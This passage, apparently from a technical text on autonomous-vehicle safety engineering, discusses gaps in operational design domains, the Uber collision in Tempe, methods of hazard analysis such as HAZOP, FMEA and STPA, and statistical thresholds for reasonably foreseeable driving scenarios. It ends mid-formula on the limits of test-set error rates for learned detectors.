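Even a coarse description of the operating conditions can produce too many combinations to test thoroughly. Ten attributes with five values each give almost 9.8 million combinations. The van company's 10,000 hours of test driving would allow less than four seconds for each if the hours were spread evenly, but real driving mostly repeats the common combinations.

Attributes missing from the list are a bigger problem, because combining the listed attributes cannot produce them. Madala and Do note in *Resolving Confusion of Unknowns in Autonomous Vehicles* that a pedestrian alone has many attributes, including the type and colour of clothing, and that some road features exist in only a few places. If the list omits the pattern of a coat, the striped coat will not appear in any of the 9.8 million combinations.

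The domain also changes after the team has described it. According to Abrecht and colleagues, detectors whose training data contain no electric scooters would generally label a scooter rider as a pedestrian. A scooter moves several times faster than a person on foot, so software that uses walking pace to predict the rider's position will get it wrong. A test that only checks whether the detector found a person would not reveal this problem.

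An incomplete description of the operating conditions is still useful. Engineers can check the training data against it and use it to decide where and when to record data. Recordings from real streets will also contain details that nobody specified.

### The collision in Tempe

Teams leave out ordinary circumstances as well as strange ones. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. The software was driving, and the operator was looking down at a phone streaming a television show.

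Radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 350 feet away. To predict where each object would go, the software gave it a label, and most labels came with a typical goal. For example, it assumed that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane. The software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still extrapolate from their movement to predict that they would cross, but only while it kept labelling them as pedestrians. Whenever an object's label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions.

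| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between the next lane and standing still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's path |
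| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

By the time the software predicted a collision, only hard braking could have prevented one. Uber had designed the software to delay hard braking for one second in case the alarm was false, and to rely on the operator in emergencies. The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit Herzberg.

NTSB investigators found that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians" (Fortune, 2019), even though people at Uber knew that pedestrians jaywalked. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, operators told investigators that they occasionally met people crossing outside crosswalks, and Uber's training prepared operators for this. The NTSB concluded that Uber should have anticipated the risk.

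Madala and Do's terms fit the Tempe case. They call something an "unknown known" if it is within a person's knowledge but that person has not identified it, and they distinguish what is unknown to the engineers, to the vehicle and to the learned model. The operators and their trainers knew about jaywalkers, but the prediction software had no goal to assign them. A hazard search could have closed this gap by collecting what people in different departments already knew.

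The omission was one of several causes. The NTSB gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate risk assessment as a contributing factor. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking to avoid radar interference.

Adding "pedestrian crosses away from a crosswalk" to the list might not have saved Herzberg, because the software never labelled her as a pedestrian. The team also needed to consider a person pushing a bicycle and an object whose label keeps changing. Uber later changed the software to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere and to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. This result is good evidence about this scene but weaker evidence about others, because by then the engineers knew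 this scene in detail.

### Guide words

The search methods are easiest to compare on a single function of the van, "detect a pedestrian and brake". In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, the team states what the function should do and combines this statement with a fixed set of guide words to produce possible deviations.

For the van, the statement could be "when a person is in the van's path or about to enter it, detect them and brake in time". A meeting might produce these entries:

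- No: the detector does not report the person, and the van drives on.
- More: the detector reports a person who is only a picture on a bus shelter, and the van brakes hard in front of a cyclist.
- Part of: the detector reports one of two people carrying a sofa.
- Reverse: the software predicts that the person is walking away from the road when they are walking towards it.
- Other than: the detector reports the person as a bicycle.
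- Late: the detector reports the person half a second late, by which time a van at 40 km/h has travelled another 5.6 metres.

The team then discusses the causes, consequences and safeguards for each entry. Because the method starts from outputs, it works even when nobody understands how the detector reaches them. It quickly produces a fairly thorough list of the ways an output can be wrong.

HAZOP is better at identifying failures than the circumstances that cause them. The guide word "other than" quickly leads to "person reported as a bicycle", but participants still have to think of a woman pushing a bicycle. The meeting should therefore include test drivers and people who know the streets, as well as engineers.

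The wording of the opening statement also matters. If it had said "a person at a crossing", every deviation would have been limited to crossings, and the participants might never have discussed jaywalkers, however long they met.

### Failure modes

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the ways each part of the system can fail, the effect of each failure on the whole system, and any existing safeguards. The van's list would include a cracked lens, a frozen camera image, a loose cable and a leaking brake line. Many teams also score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three scores to decide what to fix first.

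The method suits hardware, because engineers have service records for parts like brake lines and can estimate how often they fail. It is much less suited to harm that occurs when every part is working. Uber's driving system reported no sensor or system failures on the trip that killed Herzberg.

A learned detector is hard to score in the table because the occurrence score for "misses a pedestrian" is often a guess. If severity is 10 and detection is 4, raising that guess from 3 to 6 doubles the product of the three scores from 120 to 240 without any new evidence.

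Smith, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, propose an addition to FMEA for learned components. They divide hazardous outputs by two questions. Did the component behave as its developers expected from validation, and was the output accurate? This gives four modes:

- Expected and accurate. A lane-keeping system correctly locates lane markings, but roadworkers have replaced them with new ones, and the car drifts into the next lane.
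- Expected, with error. Small sensor errors add up until the lane edge seems farther away than it is.
- Unexpected and accurate. A drone has learned to avoid collisions by banking left, which is the best action by its training objective. It meets an aircraft head-on, where the rules require both to bank right.
- Unexpected, with error. A detector misses a pedestrian in dark clothes against a dark background.

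The modes with accurate outputs are the most useful addition, since an engineer looking for failures would probably leave them out. For example, the van's detector might correctly report a person standing beside a bicycle, but the software predicts that the person will walk, and the person instead gets on and rides into the road.

Smith and colleagues also distinguish how accurate an output is from how accurate it needs to be for safety. Suppose the engineers count a person's position as accurate if it is within 30 centimetres. If the van plans to pass 20 centimetres from someone's elbow, a position that meets this standard is not accurate enough. The accuracy needed depends on the manoeuvre, so engineers cannot use a single accuracy figure to decide whether the detector is accurate enough for safety.

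According to the paper, better data and training objectives can prevent many expected problems, while handling unexpected ones depends more on monitoring and backup systems during operation. An analyst cannot describe the unexpected modes in much detail beforehand. Smith and colleagues offer their scheme as a guide to thinking rather than a complete list, and do not test whether analysts who use it find more hazards.

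### Unsafe control actions

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, treats accidents as control problems. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) describes how analysts model the controllers, sensors, actuators, people and surroundings, and then look for unsafe control actions.

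For the van, the team starts with the loss it wants to prevent, injury to a pedestrian. It then draws the control loop, in which cameras send images to the detector, the detector sends its output to the planning software, and the planning software commands the brakes. A remote operator can also stop the van. Next, the team considers how each command could be unsafe. The brake command could be missing when somebody is in the way, or it could be given when the way is clear and a cyclist is close behind. It could come too late, or it could end too soon, for example when a child has crossed but the parent following has not.

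Next, the team works out why a controller might act this way. The planning software may lack a correct picture of the scene even though the sensors have detected the person. The team might then ask what happens to an object's predicted path when its label changes, which was a central problem in Tempe. The engineers turn each answer into a constraint to build in, such as "the software must keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes".

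STPA also covers people and interactions, which are easy to overlook in a list of parts. An STPA analysis of Uber's cars would have included the operator as a controller, and so considered that a bored operator might stop watching. It would also have had to consider together the decisions to delay braking by one second and to disconnect the Volvo system. Each decision had a technical reason, but together they left the operator as the only protection in an emergency.

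The method does not reveal which scenes will confuse the detector. It can establish that the van must not mistake a person for a barrier, but nothing in the control diagram shows that a striped coat could cause that mistake. The method also depends on the diagram being complete. If the team forgets to include a warehouse worker's ability to restart the van, it will not examine that command.

### Triggering conditions

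ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard for hazards that arise without a fault, adds a search for triggering conditions. A triggering condition is a feature of a situation that turns a weakness of the system into hazardous behaviour. In the striped-coat example, the weakness is that the detector relies on stripes to recognise barriers. The coat is the triggering condition, the wrong label is the faulty output, and the van passing too close is the hazardous behaviour.

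A team can search this chain from either end. It can start from the domain, going through the attributes and considering how each could affect the camera, the detector and the planning software. Low sun may blind the camera, an umbrella may hide a person's head, and a parked lorry may hide a child until the last second. The team can also start from a known weakness in the system and look for situations that would expose it. If the system performs poorly on small objects, for example, it may miss small children and people in wheelchairs.

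Abrecht and colleagues point out that different triggering conditions can cause the same error but need different remedies, so the team should record each condition separately. For example, a lens wiper helps with rain but not with striped coats.

To help teams find weaknesses, Abrecht and colleagues, who work at Bosch, catalogue 14 "safety concerns" about deep neural networks. They expanded an earlier list of nine after discussions with safety experts. The concerns fall into four groups:

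- The open world, which engineers cannot fully specify or sample and which changes over time.
- The data, which may have wrong labels or come from a different camera, or may include near-identical images in both the training and the test set.
- The network itself, which may react strongly to small changes in the image or give unreliable estimates of its own confidence.
- The evaluation, which may use averages that count a distant pedestrian as heavily as one just in front of the van.

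The catalogue is a good source of questions for the team. For instance, "small changes in the image" suggests testing whether the detector loses a walking person in some frames of a video. The catalogue covers only perception networks that learn by supervised training and have no feedback loop, so the van's planning software needs a separate search.

*A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) describes how ISO 21448 divides scenarios into four areas, according to whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. The aim is to reduce the risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios. Searching for triggering conditions mainly moves scenarios from unknown to known. Conditions missing from both the list of attributes and the list of weaknesses stay unknown, so the standard also requires validation against unknown scenarios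 and monitoring after release.

| Method | Starting point | Finds well | Tends to miss | Difficulty it helps with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAZOP | The intended function | Wrong, missing or late outputs | Scenes that cause them | Unlisted circumstances, if the right people attend |
| FMEA | Each part | Broken parts and their effects | Harm when nothing is broken | Unknown response and frequency, mainly for hardware |
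| STPA | The control loop | Unsafe commands, interactions, human roles | Visual details that mislead a detector | Unlisted circumstances |
| Triggering-condition search | Domain attributes and known weaknesses | Scenes worth testing | Anything absent from both lists | Unlisted circumstances; it also prepares tests of unknown responses |

For the van, STPA and a triggering-condition search make a sensible core because together they cover the control loop and street conditions. Checking the outputs with HAZOP takes little effort, and the hardware still needs FMEA. None of these methods measures how often children run into the road on the delivery routes, and the company needs that data before it can rank scenarios by frequency.

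### Recording what the team does not know

A hazard search also raises concerns that nobody can confirm yet. *Incorporating epistemic uncertainty into the safety assurance of socio-technical systems* (Leong, Kelly and Alexander, 2017) describes a hypothetical safety meeting before a flight trial. The operators ask whether a piece of equipment will work in a certain flight profile, and no one has the information. The project managers already knew the specification was missing but had not followed it up. A junior engineer worries that the pilot will have too much to do, but is unsure whether this matters and stays quiet. The meeting ends without a record of either concern.

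Their remedy has two parts. The first is a checklist of possible causes, which they compiled from the literature on more than 30 safety-related topics and grouped under six headings: human, organisation, technology, process, information and environment. The team takes two elements of the system, such as an engineer and a repair procedure, and uses the checklist to look for ways one could affect the other.

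The second part is tracking the causes. The team adds definite causes directly to the hazard analysis and records plausible but uncertain ones separately. It reviews the uncertain ones whenever new information arrives, such as a test result. The team keeps this record open throughout the system's life and uses it in the safety case. Leong and colleagues want teams to begin the safety case during early design, while they can still change the system cheaply.

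An entry for the van might record that the detector's response to a person pushing a bicycle across an unlit junction is unknown, and that the perception team is responsible for testing it with 50 staged crossings on the test track before night deliveries begin.

Leong and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on the checklist, because it cannot include every cause. It also covers only direct links between two elements. A team can trace longer chains, such as a budget cut that reduces training and so leads to a bad repair, but the effort rises quickly with each extra link. The tracking is probably more valuable than the checklist, since a team can use it with any search method.

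### How much a search finds

Leong and colleagues tried their checklist on a worked example from ARP4761, a guideline for assessing the safety of civil aircraft. The example concerns an aircraft slowing down on the runway. It already listed five ways this function could fail and six environmental or emergency conditions, including a wet or icy runway.

The checklist led to three further causes: bad practices might distract the pilot during braking, the ground crew might lack training for emergencies, and a wet runway might make the tyres skim over the water, so that the automatic braking system does not detect that the aircraft has landed. The wet runway was on the original list, but its effect on the touchdown sensor was not obvious from that list. Analysts can therefore list a circumstance and still miss an important consequence of it.

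They also examined ten types of diagram from a British military framework for describing systems. None represented all six groups of causes, and most did not explicitly show the environment. A team that works from one diagram is likely to miss whatever that diagram leaves out.

These exercises show that the checklist can extend an analysis, but they do not measure how complete the analysis is. The checklist's inventors applied it themselves to a textbook example and had no independent list they could use to check for omissions.

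Abbaspour and colleagues, engineers at Qualcomm, used two standards to analyse a driver-assistance feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. The hazard is that the feature switches on somewhere unsuitable. Under ISO 26262, the result was "quality management", the rating for functions that need no special safety measures. Under ISO 21448, the same hazard, with the same severity and controllability ratings, required further assessment of residual risk.

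Much of the difference comes from how the standards treat exposure, meaning how often people are in the situation. Under ISO 26262, a hazard with these ratings needs no special measures if exposure is low. ISO 21448 requires further analysis whenever the severity and controllability ratings are above zero. Both analyses had found the hazard, so even after a good search, a team can drop a hazard when it filters the list.

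The van company can measure its own search more directly by giving two teams the same documents, keeping them apart, and comparing their lists after agreeing on how finely to describe a hazard. If one team finds 60 hazards, the other finds 50, and 20 appear on both lists, there are 90 different hazards, so the better team found at most two-thirds of them. The true share is lower if both teams missed some hazards, which is likely when they have the same training and read the same textbooks.

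The company could also use a language model as an extra analyst and should judge it in the same way. It should count the valid hazards that only the model found and the suggestions that the teams had to reject, because plausible but wrong entries take time to check.

### Signs of a shallow search

A reviewer who did not attend the meetings can still learn a lot from the documents:

- Every hazard begins with a broken part. The team has probably used FMEA alone and has not considered a system that works as designed in a situation its designers overlooked.
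- The detector has a single row, such as "fails to detect pedestrian". The team has not looked for the conditions that cause a miss.
- People in the analysis behave as the traffic rules say they should. Nobody crosses away from a crossing, lies in the road or walks beside a bicycle.
- The test drivers know things that the list does not contain. The reviewer can take 20 odd events from their logs, or the topics in their training course, and look for each one. This check would have exposed the gap at Uber.
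- The domain excludes conditions that the van cannot recognise, such as "heavy fog" when it has no reliable way to measure fog.
- "The operator will intervene" appears as the safeguard for many hazards, but no entry considers an operator who is distracted, slow or busy with another van.
- Every likelihood has a number and no entry says "unknown". With a learned component, this usually means that somebody filled the gaps with guesses.
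- All the entries date from the same week. If months of test driving have added nothing to the list, either the first search was extraordinarily good or nobody has opened the file since.

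## Setting a frequency threshold for foreseeable scenarios

A hazard list may contain an entry such as "the vehicle ahead brakes", which covers everything from a gentle slowdown to an emergency stop. Analysts still have to decide how hard the braking must be before they can leave it out. The same question arises in applying UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, which uses the phrase "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". In *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable*, de Gelder and Op den Camp (2023), of the Dutch research organisation TNO, proposed a way to calculate both foreseeability and preventability.

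One approach sets limits on how extreme a scenario can be, so that a driver encounters scenarios beyond those limits only at a chosen rate per hour. Scenarios within the limits count as reasonably foreseeable. A collision in one of these scenarios counts as preventable if a simulated attentive driver would usually avoid it.

### Categories, parameters and exposure

The engineers first divide the operational design domain into scenario categories, such as "a vehicle cuts in". They then describe each scenario with a few numerical parameters. For a braking vehicle ahead, de Gelder and Op den Camp use its initial speed, the share of that speed it loses, and its average deceleration. For a cut-in, they use the gap between the vehicles, the speed of the driver's own car, and the other vehicle's speed as a fraction of the car's.

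The engineers also need the exposure, which is how often each category occurs per hour of driving. In the TNO data, 20 experienced drivers each drove the same instrumented car around a 50 km route six times, in daylight and good weather. The drives totalled 63 hours. Software tagged what the other vehicles were doing and searched for combinations of tags, such as "leading vehicle" together with "decelerating". It found 1,300 decelerations of a vehicle ahead, 297 cut-ins and 291 approaches to a slower vehicle. The exposure for decelerations is therefore 1,300/63, or 20.6 per hour.

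The limits follow from

E × (1 − P) = ε,

where E is the exposure, P is the probability that a scenario's parameters lie within the limits, and ε is the threshold, in scenarios per hour. With a threshold of 0.1 per hour, the limits for decelerations must take in 99.5 percent of them, since 0.1/20.6 is about 0.5 percent. Cut-ins are rarer, at 4.7 per hour, so their limits need to take in only 97.9 percent.

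An earlier method by Nakamura and colleagues keeps a fixed share of the scenarios in each category, such as 99 percent. In the TNO data, that would leave out one deceleration every five hours but only one cut-in every 21 hours. Accounting for exposure, or how often each category occurs, applies the same frequency threshold to all categories.

The equation usually has many solutions, because engineers can loosen the limit on speed, tighten the limit on deceleration, and get the same total. Two teams with the same data and threshold can therefore set different limits, and each should record why it chose its own.

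### Estimating the rare values

To find P, the engineers need to know how the parameters vary, including at values they have rarely seen. De Gelder and Op den Camp try two ways of estimating this variation.

Kernel density estimation places a small bell curve on every recorded scenario and adds the curves together. It can handle several parameters at once and assumes nothing about the overall shape of the distribution. Beyond the most extreme recording, however, the estimate consists only of the tails of the outermost few bell curves. The researchers chose bell curves to keep the calculation manageable and acknowledge that nothing else justifies the choice.

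Extreme value theory, the statistics of rare extremes, uses only the recordings above a high cut-off u. If z is the amount by which a value exceeds the cut-off, its distribution is approximately

G(z) = 1 − (1 + γz/β)^(−1/γ),

where β sets the scale and γ sets how slowly the tail thins out. A theorem justifies this formula for a wide class of distributions as the cut-off rises, so there is at least a reason to trust it somewhat beyond the data. For decelerations, the cut-off was 1.18 m/s², which left the hardest 10 percent, and the fit gave γ = 0.051 and β = 0.36 m/s². The upper limit x then comes from

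E × 0.1 × (1 − G(x − u)) = ε.

The two methods gave these limits:

| Category and parameter | Kernel, 0.1 per hour | Extreme value, 0.1 per hour | Kernel, 0.01 per hour | Extreme value, 0.01 per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead brakes: highest average deceleration (m/s²) | 3.01 | 2.34 | 5.41 | 3.36 |
| Cut-in: lowest speed, as a fraction of own speed | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Slower vehicle ahead: lowest speed, as a fraction of own speed | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.27 |

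The kernel method limits several parameters jointly, whereas the extreme-value limit ignores speed, so the paired figures are not strictly the same quantity. Under the kernel method, a vehicle ahead that exceeds the range's speed limit counts towards the allowed exceedances, and the deceleration limit has to be higher to compensate.

This explains little of the gap between 5.41 and 3.36 m/s². Under the extreme-value fit, a driver encounters braking harder than 5.41 m/s² about once in 5,000 hours, whereas the threshold allows one scenario beyond the limits every 100 hours. For the two rates to agree, excessive speed would have to account for almost all of the allowed scenarios. Most of the gap must therefore come from the difference in tails.

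### How far 63 hours can reach

At a threshold of 0.01 per hour, 63 hours of driving should contain an average of 0.63 scenarios beyond the limit, and there is a 53 percent chance that they contain none. The recordings therefore provide very little evidence of where the limit belongs, and the estimate depends mostly on the assumed shape of the tail. De Gelder and Op den Camp make the same point about their kernel limits, which at this threshold lie beyond the most extreme recordings. As a rule of thumb, they recommend roughly 1/ε hours of data. For this threshold that is 100 hours, which would still contain only one scenario beyond the limit on average.

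The extreme-value fit for braking uses 130 decelerations, so the standard error of γ is about 0.09 even if the events are independent. They may not be, because they come from 20 drivers on one route, so a value of 0.14 is quite plausible. With β unchanged, that value would raise the limit at 0.01 per hour from 3.4 to 4.0 m/s², which an engineer could accept. At a threshold of once in 100,000 hours, it would raise the limit from about 7 to about 13 m/s², which is harder than any ordinary car can brake.

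Some of the published limits also conflict with common sense. Every driver expects to come up behind a stopped vehicle at some point. But a stopped vehicle has a speed fraction of zero, which is outside the limits for "slower vehicle ahead" at both thresholds. An emergency stop at 7 m/s² is also outside the limits for braking. Regulation 157 separately requires the car to stop behind a stationary vehicle. It also requires the car to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead that brakes as hard as it can, unless that vehicle has just cut in and shortened the gap.

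The regulation's approach to braking is better wherever a physical maximum exists and the system can cope with it, because engineers can design for the hardest possible stop without estimating how often it happens. A frequency threshold is more useful for parameters without such a maximum, or where designing for the extreme would stop traffic. For example, no car could drive past a row of parked cars if it had to allow for a child emerging from any gap, at any speed, one metre ahead.

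De Gelder and Op den Camp say that their two thresholds are only illustrations and that large-scale use may call for a much lower one. They also say the data should match the operational design domain. Their data would suit a system used on the same route by day in good weather, but a company would need further arguments to use the data elsewhere. The data are of little use for the delivery van because none of the three categories involves a pedestrian.

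They compare their limits with those from Nakamura's method and write that nobody can say which is better because "there is no objective truth". That is too pessimistic about the frequencies, because vehicles on a given route brake harder than 5 m/s² at some rate that enough recordings would reveal.

### What an attentive driver could prevent

De Gelder and Op den Camp use a standard traffic model to decide which collisions a careful driver could have prevented. Their simulated driver keeps a time gap of 1.2 seconds, takes 0.92 seconds on average to react, brakes at up to 6 m/s², and ignores vehicles more than 150 metres away. The reaction time varies from run to run, so the same scenario can end with or without a collision.

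They use this driver for two comparisons, one of which covers a whole category of scenarios. In 10,000 simulations of each category, the driver had 9 collisions with braking vehicles, 24 with vehicles that cut in and none with slower vehicles. Because collisions were rare, the researchers ran further simulations that concentrated on dangerous scenarios and corrected for the over-sampling. The estimated collision probabilities, which a developer could aim to stay below, were 0.08 percent for a deceleration, 0.2 percent for a cut-in and 0.0003 percent for an approach to a slower vehicle.

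The other comparison treats each scenario separately. The researchers repeated a scenario until they were 99 percent sure whether the driver would collide in more than half the runs, up to a maximum of 100 runs. For example, if a vehicle ahead brakes at 5 m/s² until it has lost 85 percent of its speed, the driver can usually prevent a collision when both vehicles start at 20 m/s (72 km/h) but not when they start at 30 m/s. The cut-off of one half is a second threshold that somebody has to choose, and it classes a collision that attentive drivers avoid 45 percent of the time as unpreventable.

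The scenario-by-scenario comparison fits Regulation 157 better. A category average, like the UK Act's overall standard, allows collisions that any attentive driver would avoid. De Gelder and Op den Camp leave open whether authorities and the public would accept such collisions. They also warn that requiring vehicles to meet the standard in every scenario could delay ones that would have made traffic safer overall.

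A category average is also hard to demonstrate by testing. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports that the driving software Autoware Universe completed 108 cut-in runs without a collision. Even if those runs were a random sample of real cut-ins, they would show with 95 percent confidence only that the collision probability is below about 2.7 percent, 13 times the simulated driver's figure.

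The simulated driver does not seem very skilled. Multiplying the collision probabilities by the exposures gives one collision with a braking vehicle every 62 hours and one with a cutting-in vehicle every 103 hours, whereas real drivers go thousands of hours between collisions. Part of the excess may come from the kernel tail, which generates harsher scenarios than the recordings contain, and part from the simulated driver's inability to anticipate trouble or steer around it. A system judged against this benchmark would be excused for many collisions that real people avoid. The researchers acknowledge that their model is simple and that anyone using the method for a real approval needs evidence that the simulations are realistic.

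The driver models in Regulation 157 have similar problems. In *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) tested both models on 38 real near-crashes from an American study of everyday driving. In each, a slower vehicle had cut in and the human driver had braked in time. The researchers reconstructed these events and replaced the driver's braking with each model's response.

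One of these models begins to react when the other vehicle is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. It waits a fixed 1.15 seconds and then brakes only if a collision is less than two seconds away. It responded in 34 of the 38 events, usually later than the human, with a median delay of half a second, and it crashed in three. The other, the Fuzzy Safety Model, predicts where both vehicles are heading and brakes in proportion to the threat. It never crashed, but it braked earlier than the human in 28 events, and in five of those more than two seconds earlier.

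The sample is small, and because it contains no crashes, no model could have avoided more crashes than the human drivers did. But the drivers were mostly young and probably no more careful than average, so a model of a careful driver should have avoided crashing too. An authority using the late-braking model could classify a collision as unpreventable even though ordinary drivers prevent it. The early-braking model might make the standard too strict, since it sometimes reacts to small sideways movements that a competent driver would ignore.

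Researchers are working on better models of how people drive. The one in *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) reproduced how often people crashed in a scenario it had not been fitted to, and its median reaction times were generally within 0.2 seconds of theirs. The EU project BERTHA has developed models of the diversity of human driving, according to Connected Automated Driving's *Bringing Human Behaviour into Automated Driving Validation* (2026). Even with a perfectly realistic model, regulators would still have to decide which drivers are careful enough to serve as the standard.

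### What a few parameters leave out

Suppose two vehicles each slow down at an average of 3 m/s² for four seconds. One brakes steadily, while the other brakes at 1 m/s² for two seconds and then at 5 m/s² for two more, so the driver behind has less warning of the hard braking. If a description includes only the average, the two scenarios look identical.

TNO researchers De Gelder and Op den Camp (2024) later tested, in *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, whether simplifying recorded vehicle movements changes which simulations end in failure. They took 362 cut-ins, 819 cut-outs (where the vehicle ahead changes lane and reveals a slower one) and 482 decelerations from drone videos of German motorways, and simulated each with the recorded movements and again with simplified ones. To provoke enough failures, they repeated every scenario with ten time gaps, from 2 seconds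 down to 0.2.

For braking vehicles, the simplified versions with a standard deceleration curve missed many failures that occurred with the recorded movements. For cut-ins, treating the lane change as instantaneous generally produced false failures, because the simulated driver had less time to react. The 2023 study used a standard curve for braking, and its cut-ins had no parameter for sideways movement. Its collision probabilities could therefore be too low for braking vehicles and too high for cut-ins.

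The number of collisions in simulation also depended heavily on the driver model. In 4,820 braking simulations that used the recorded movements, four models meant to represent a skilled and attentive driver had 2,202, 1,303, 15 and 6 collisions. The two with the most collisions do not account for the deceleration of the vehicle ahead, so they start to brake too late.

Adding parameters usually brought the simplified scenarios closer to the recordings, but it also makes the limits harder to estimate because the same recordings have to cover many more combinations. De Gelder and Op den Camp recommend that Regulation 157 require manufacturers to justify their choice of parameters for the given system, scenario type and pass mark. They also suggest replaying some recorded scenarios unchanged to check that the simplified ones are still adequate.

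The choice of parameters can unintentionally exclude scenarios. In two of the Autoware runs, the vehicles already overlapped lengthwise when the test began. The 2023 parameters require a positive gap, so they cannot describe that situation, and no threshold would bring it within the limits.

### Choosing the threshold

The threshold has to suit the whole fleet. With a threshold of once per 100 hours, the 200 delivery vans would together meet 20 scenarios a day beyond the limits in each category, compared with one every 50 days with a threshold of once per 100,000 hours.

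Engineers can use accident statistics to choose the rate. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) describes an example in ISO 21448 for automatic emergency braking. The engineers calculate the average distance between rear-end collisions by dividing the distance that all vehicles drive in a year by the number of such collisions. The system may not brake without cause more often than once in that distance, and the engineers can add a safety factor. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) points out that EU Regulation 2022/1426 sets a target accident rate per hour. A team could work backwards from such a figure in the same way.

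Suppose the van company accepts one collision per 100,000 hours from scenarios beyond its limits, and has 50 categories of scenario. If it pessimistically assumes that every such scenario ends in a collision, scenarios in each category may exceed the limits only once in 5 million hours. By the 1/ε rule, the company would need 5 million hours of data, which the whole fleet would take almost seven years to collect. The company can relax the threshold if tests beyond the limits show that the van usually avoids a collision, which is a good reason to keep testing scenarios that no longer count as foreseeable.

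The effect of a frequency threshold depends largely on how the scenarios outside it are handled. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0* (2026) sorts events by whether they are foreseeable and whether they are preventable, and evaluates only those that are both. Under the framework, the system should reduce the harm from foreseeable events that nobody could prevent. Unforeseeable but preventable events should serve as lessons for later versions, and society should deal with the rest through insurance and similar measures. Under such a scheme, a small change in the threshold can remove a deadly scenario from the evaluation.

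Calculating total risk avoids this sharp cutoff. Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025), in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, describe how to multiply each scenario's exposure by the probability of a crash and the severity of its consequences, then add up the results. A rare scenario then contributes a little to the total instead of being excluded. But the total still depends on the estimated tails, and it covers only the categories that someone has identified.

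In the same paper, they present the foreseeability statistics as one piece of evidence for the safety case, alongside test results and proof that the simulation tools are valid. To get enough data on rare scenarios, they want to link the scenario databases that companies and research institutes keep across Europe, so that engineers can search them together. They also want monitoring after release to pick up scenarios missing from those databases. They acknowledge that regulators still lack numerical acceptance criteria for most scenarios.

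For the van, children who run out from between parked cars are a more useful category than motorway cut-ins. Suppose the company searches its 10,000 hours of recordings and finds 50 cases, an exposure of 0.005 per hour. With a threshold of once in 100,000 hours, the limits must cover all but one case in 500, and the company cannot tell from 50 cases what the most extreme of 500 looks like. It could start by having the van drive slowly beside parked cars, then refit the limits as the fleet collects about ten new cases a day.

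The company should also count the cases beyond the limits. The fleet would drive 60,000 hours in its first 30 days, so the fit predicts 0.6 such cases. If the vans meet three or more, which has only about a 2 percent chance under the fit, the company should revise the limits before it raises the speed.

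## Finding what the training data leave out

Even if the company learns exactly how often children run out from between parked cars, it still has to know how reliably the detector finds them. A good test score is weak evidence of how the detector performs on people and in conditions that are rare or absent in the test images.

### What a test score measures

Varshney and Alemzadeh set out the standard theory. Let X be an input such as a camera image, Y the correct answer and h the learned function. The loss L might be 1 for a missed pedestrian and 0 for one the detector finds. The expected risk is the average loss over everything the component could meet, weighted by the probability density f(x, y):

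R(h) = E[L(h(X), Y)] = ∫∫ L(h(x), y) f(x, y) dy dx

Nobody knows f, so engineers cannot calculate this. They take m labelled examples and calculate the empirical risk, which is the average loss on those examples:

R_emp(h) = (1/m) Σ L(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Engineers test a model by calculating its average error on examples they kept out of training. "Risk" here means that average, which need not reflect how badly anyone would be hurt.

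The test average approaches the expected risk as the number of examples, m, grows, if the examples are drawn independently from the same distribution as the cases the component handles in use. Varshney and Alemzadeh explain why safety engineers cannot rely on this convergence.

The training examples may come from a different distribution than the data met in use, for instance if the company recorded mostly on dry days. This difference is called distribution shift. If engineers know the distribution in use, they can correct for the shift by giving more weight to the kinds of examples that are too scarce, but weighting can't help with a condition that has no examples.

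Even a sample from the right distribution leaves large gaps where inputs are improbable, and a model's output in those gaps depends on its inductive bias. For example, two detectors with the same test score could classify a mobility-scooter user differently, one as a pedestrian because of the head and shoulders and the other as a small vehicle because of the wheels.

The theory also concerns long-run averages, but any system in use makes a limited number of predictions. A van that meets two wheelchair users in a week may detect neither, even if its expected risk is very low.

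In *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, Burton (2022) writes that nobody can perfectly characterise the distribution of inputs for something as complex as automated driving. Any measured failure rate therefore only approximates the rate on the road.

### Rare groups behind a good average

Suppose the van's test set contains 100,000 pedestrians and the detector finds 99.9 percent of them, missing 100. If the set includes 100 mobility-scooter users, the detector may have missed every one of them.

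The overall miss rate is a weighted sum over groups,

p₁m₁ + p₂m₂ + …,

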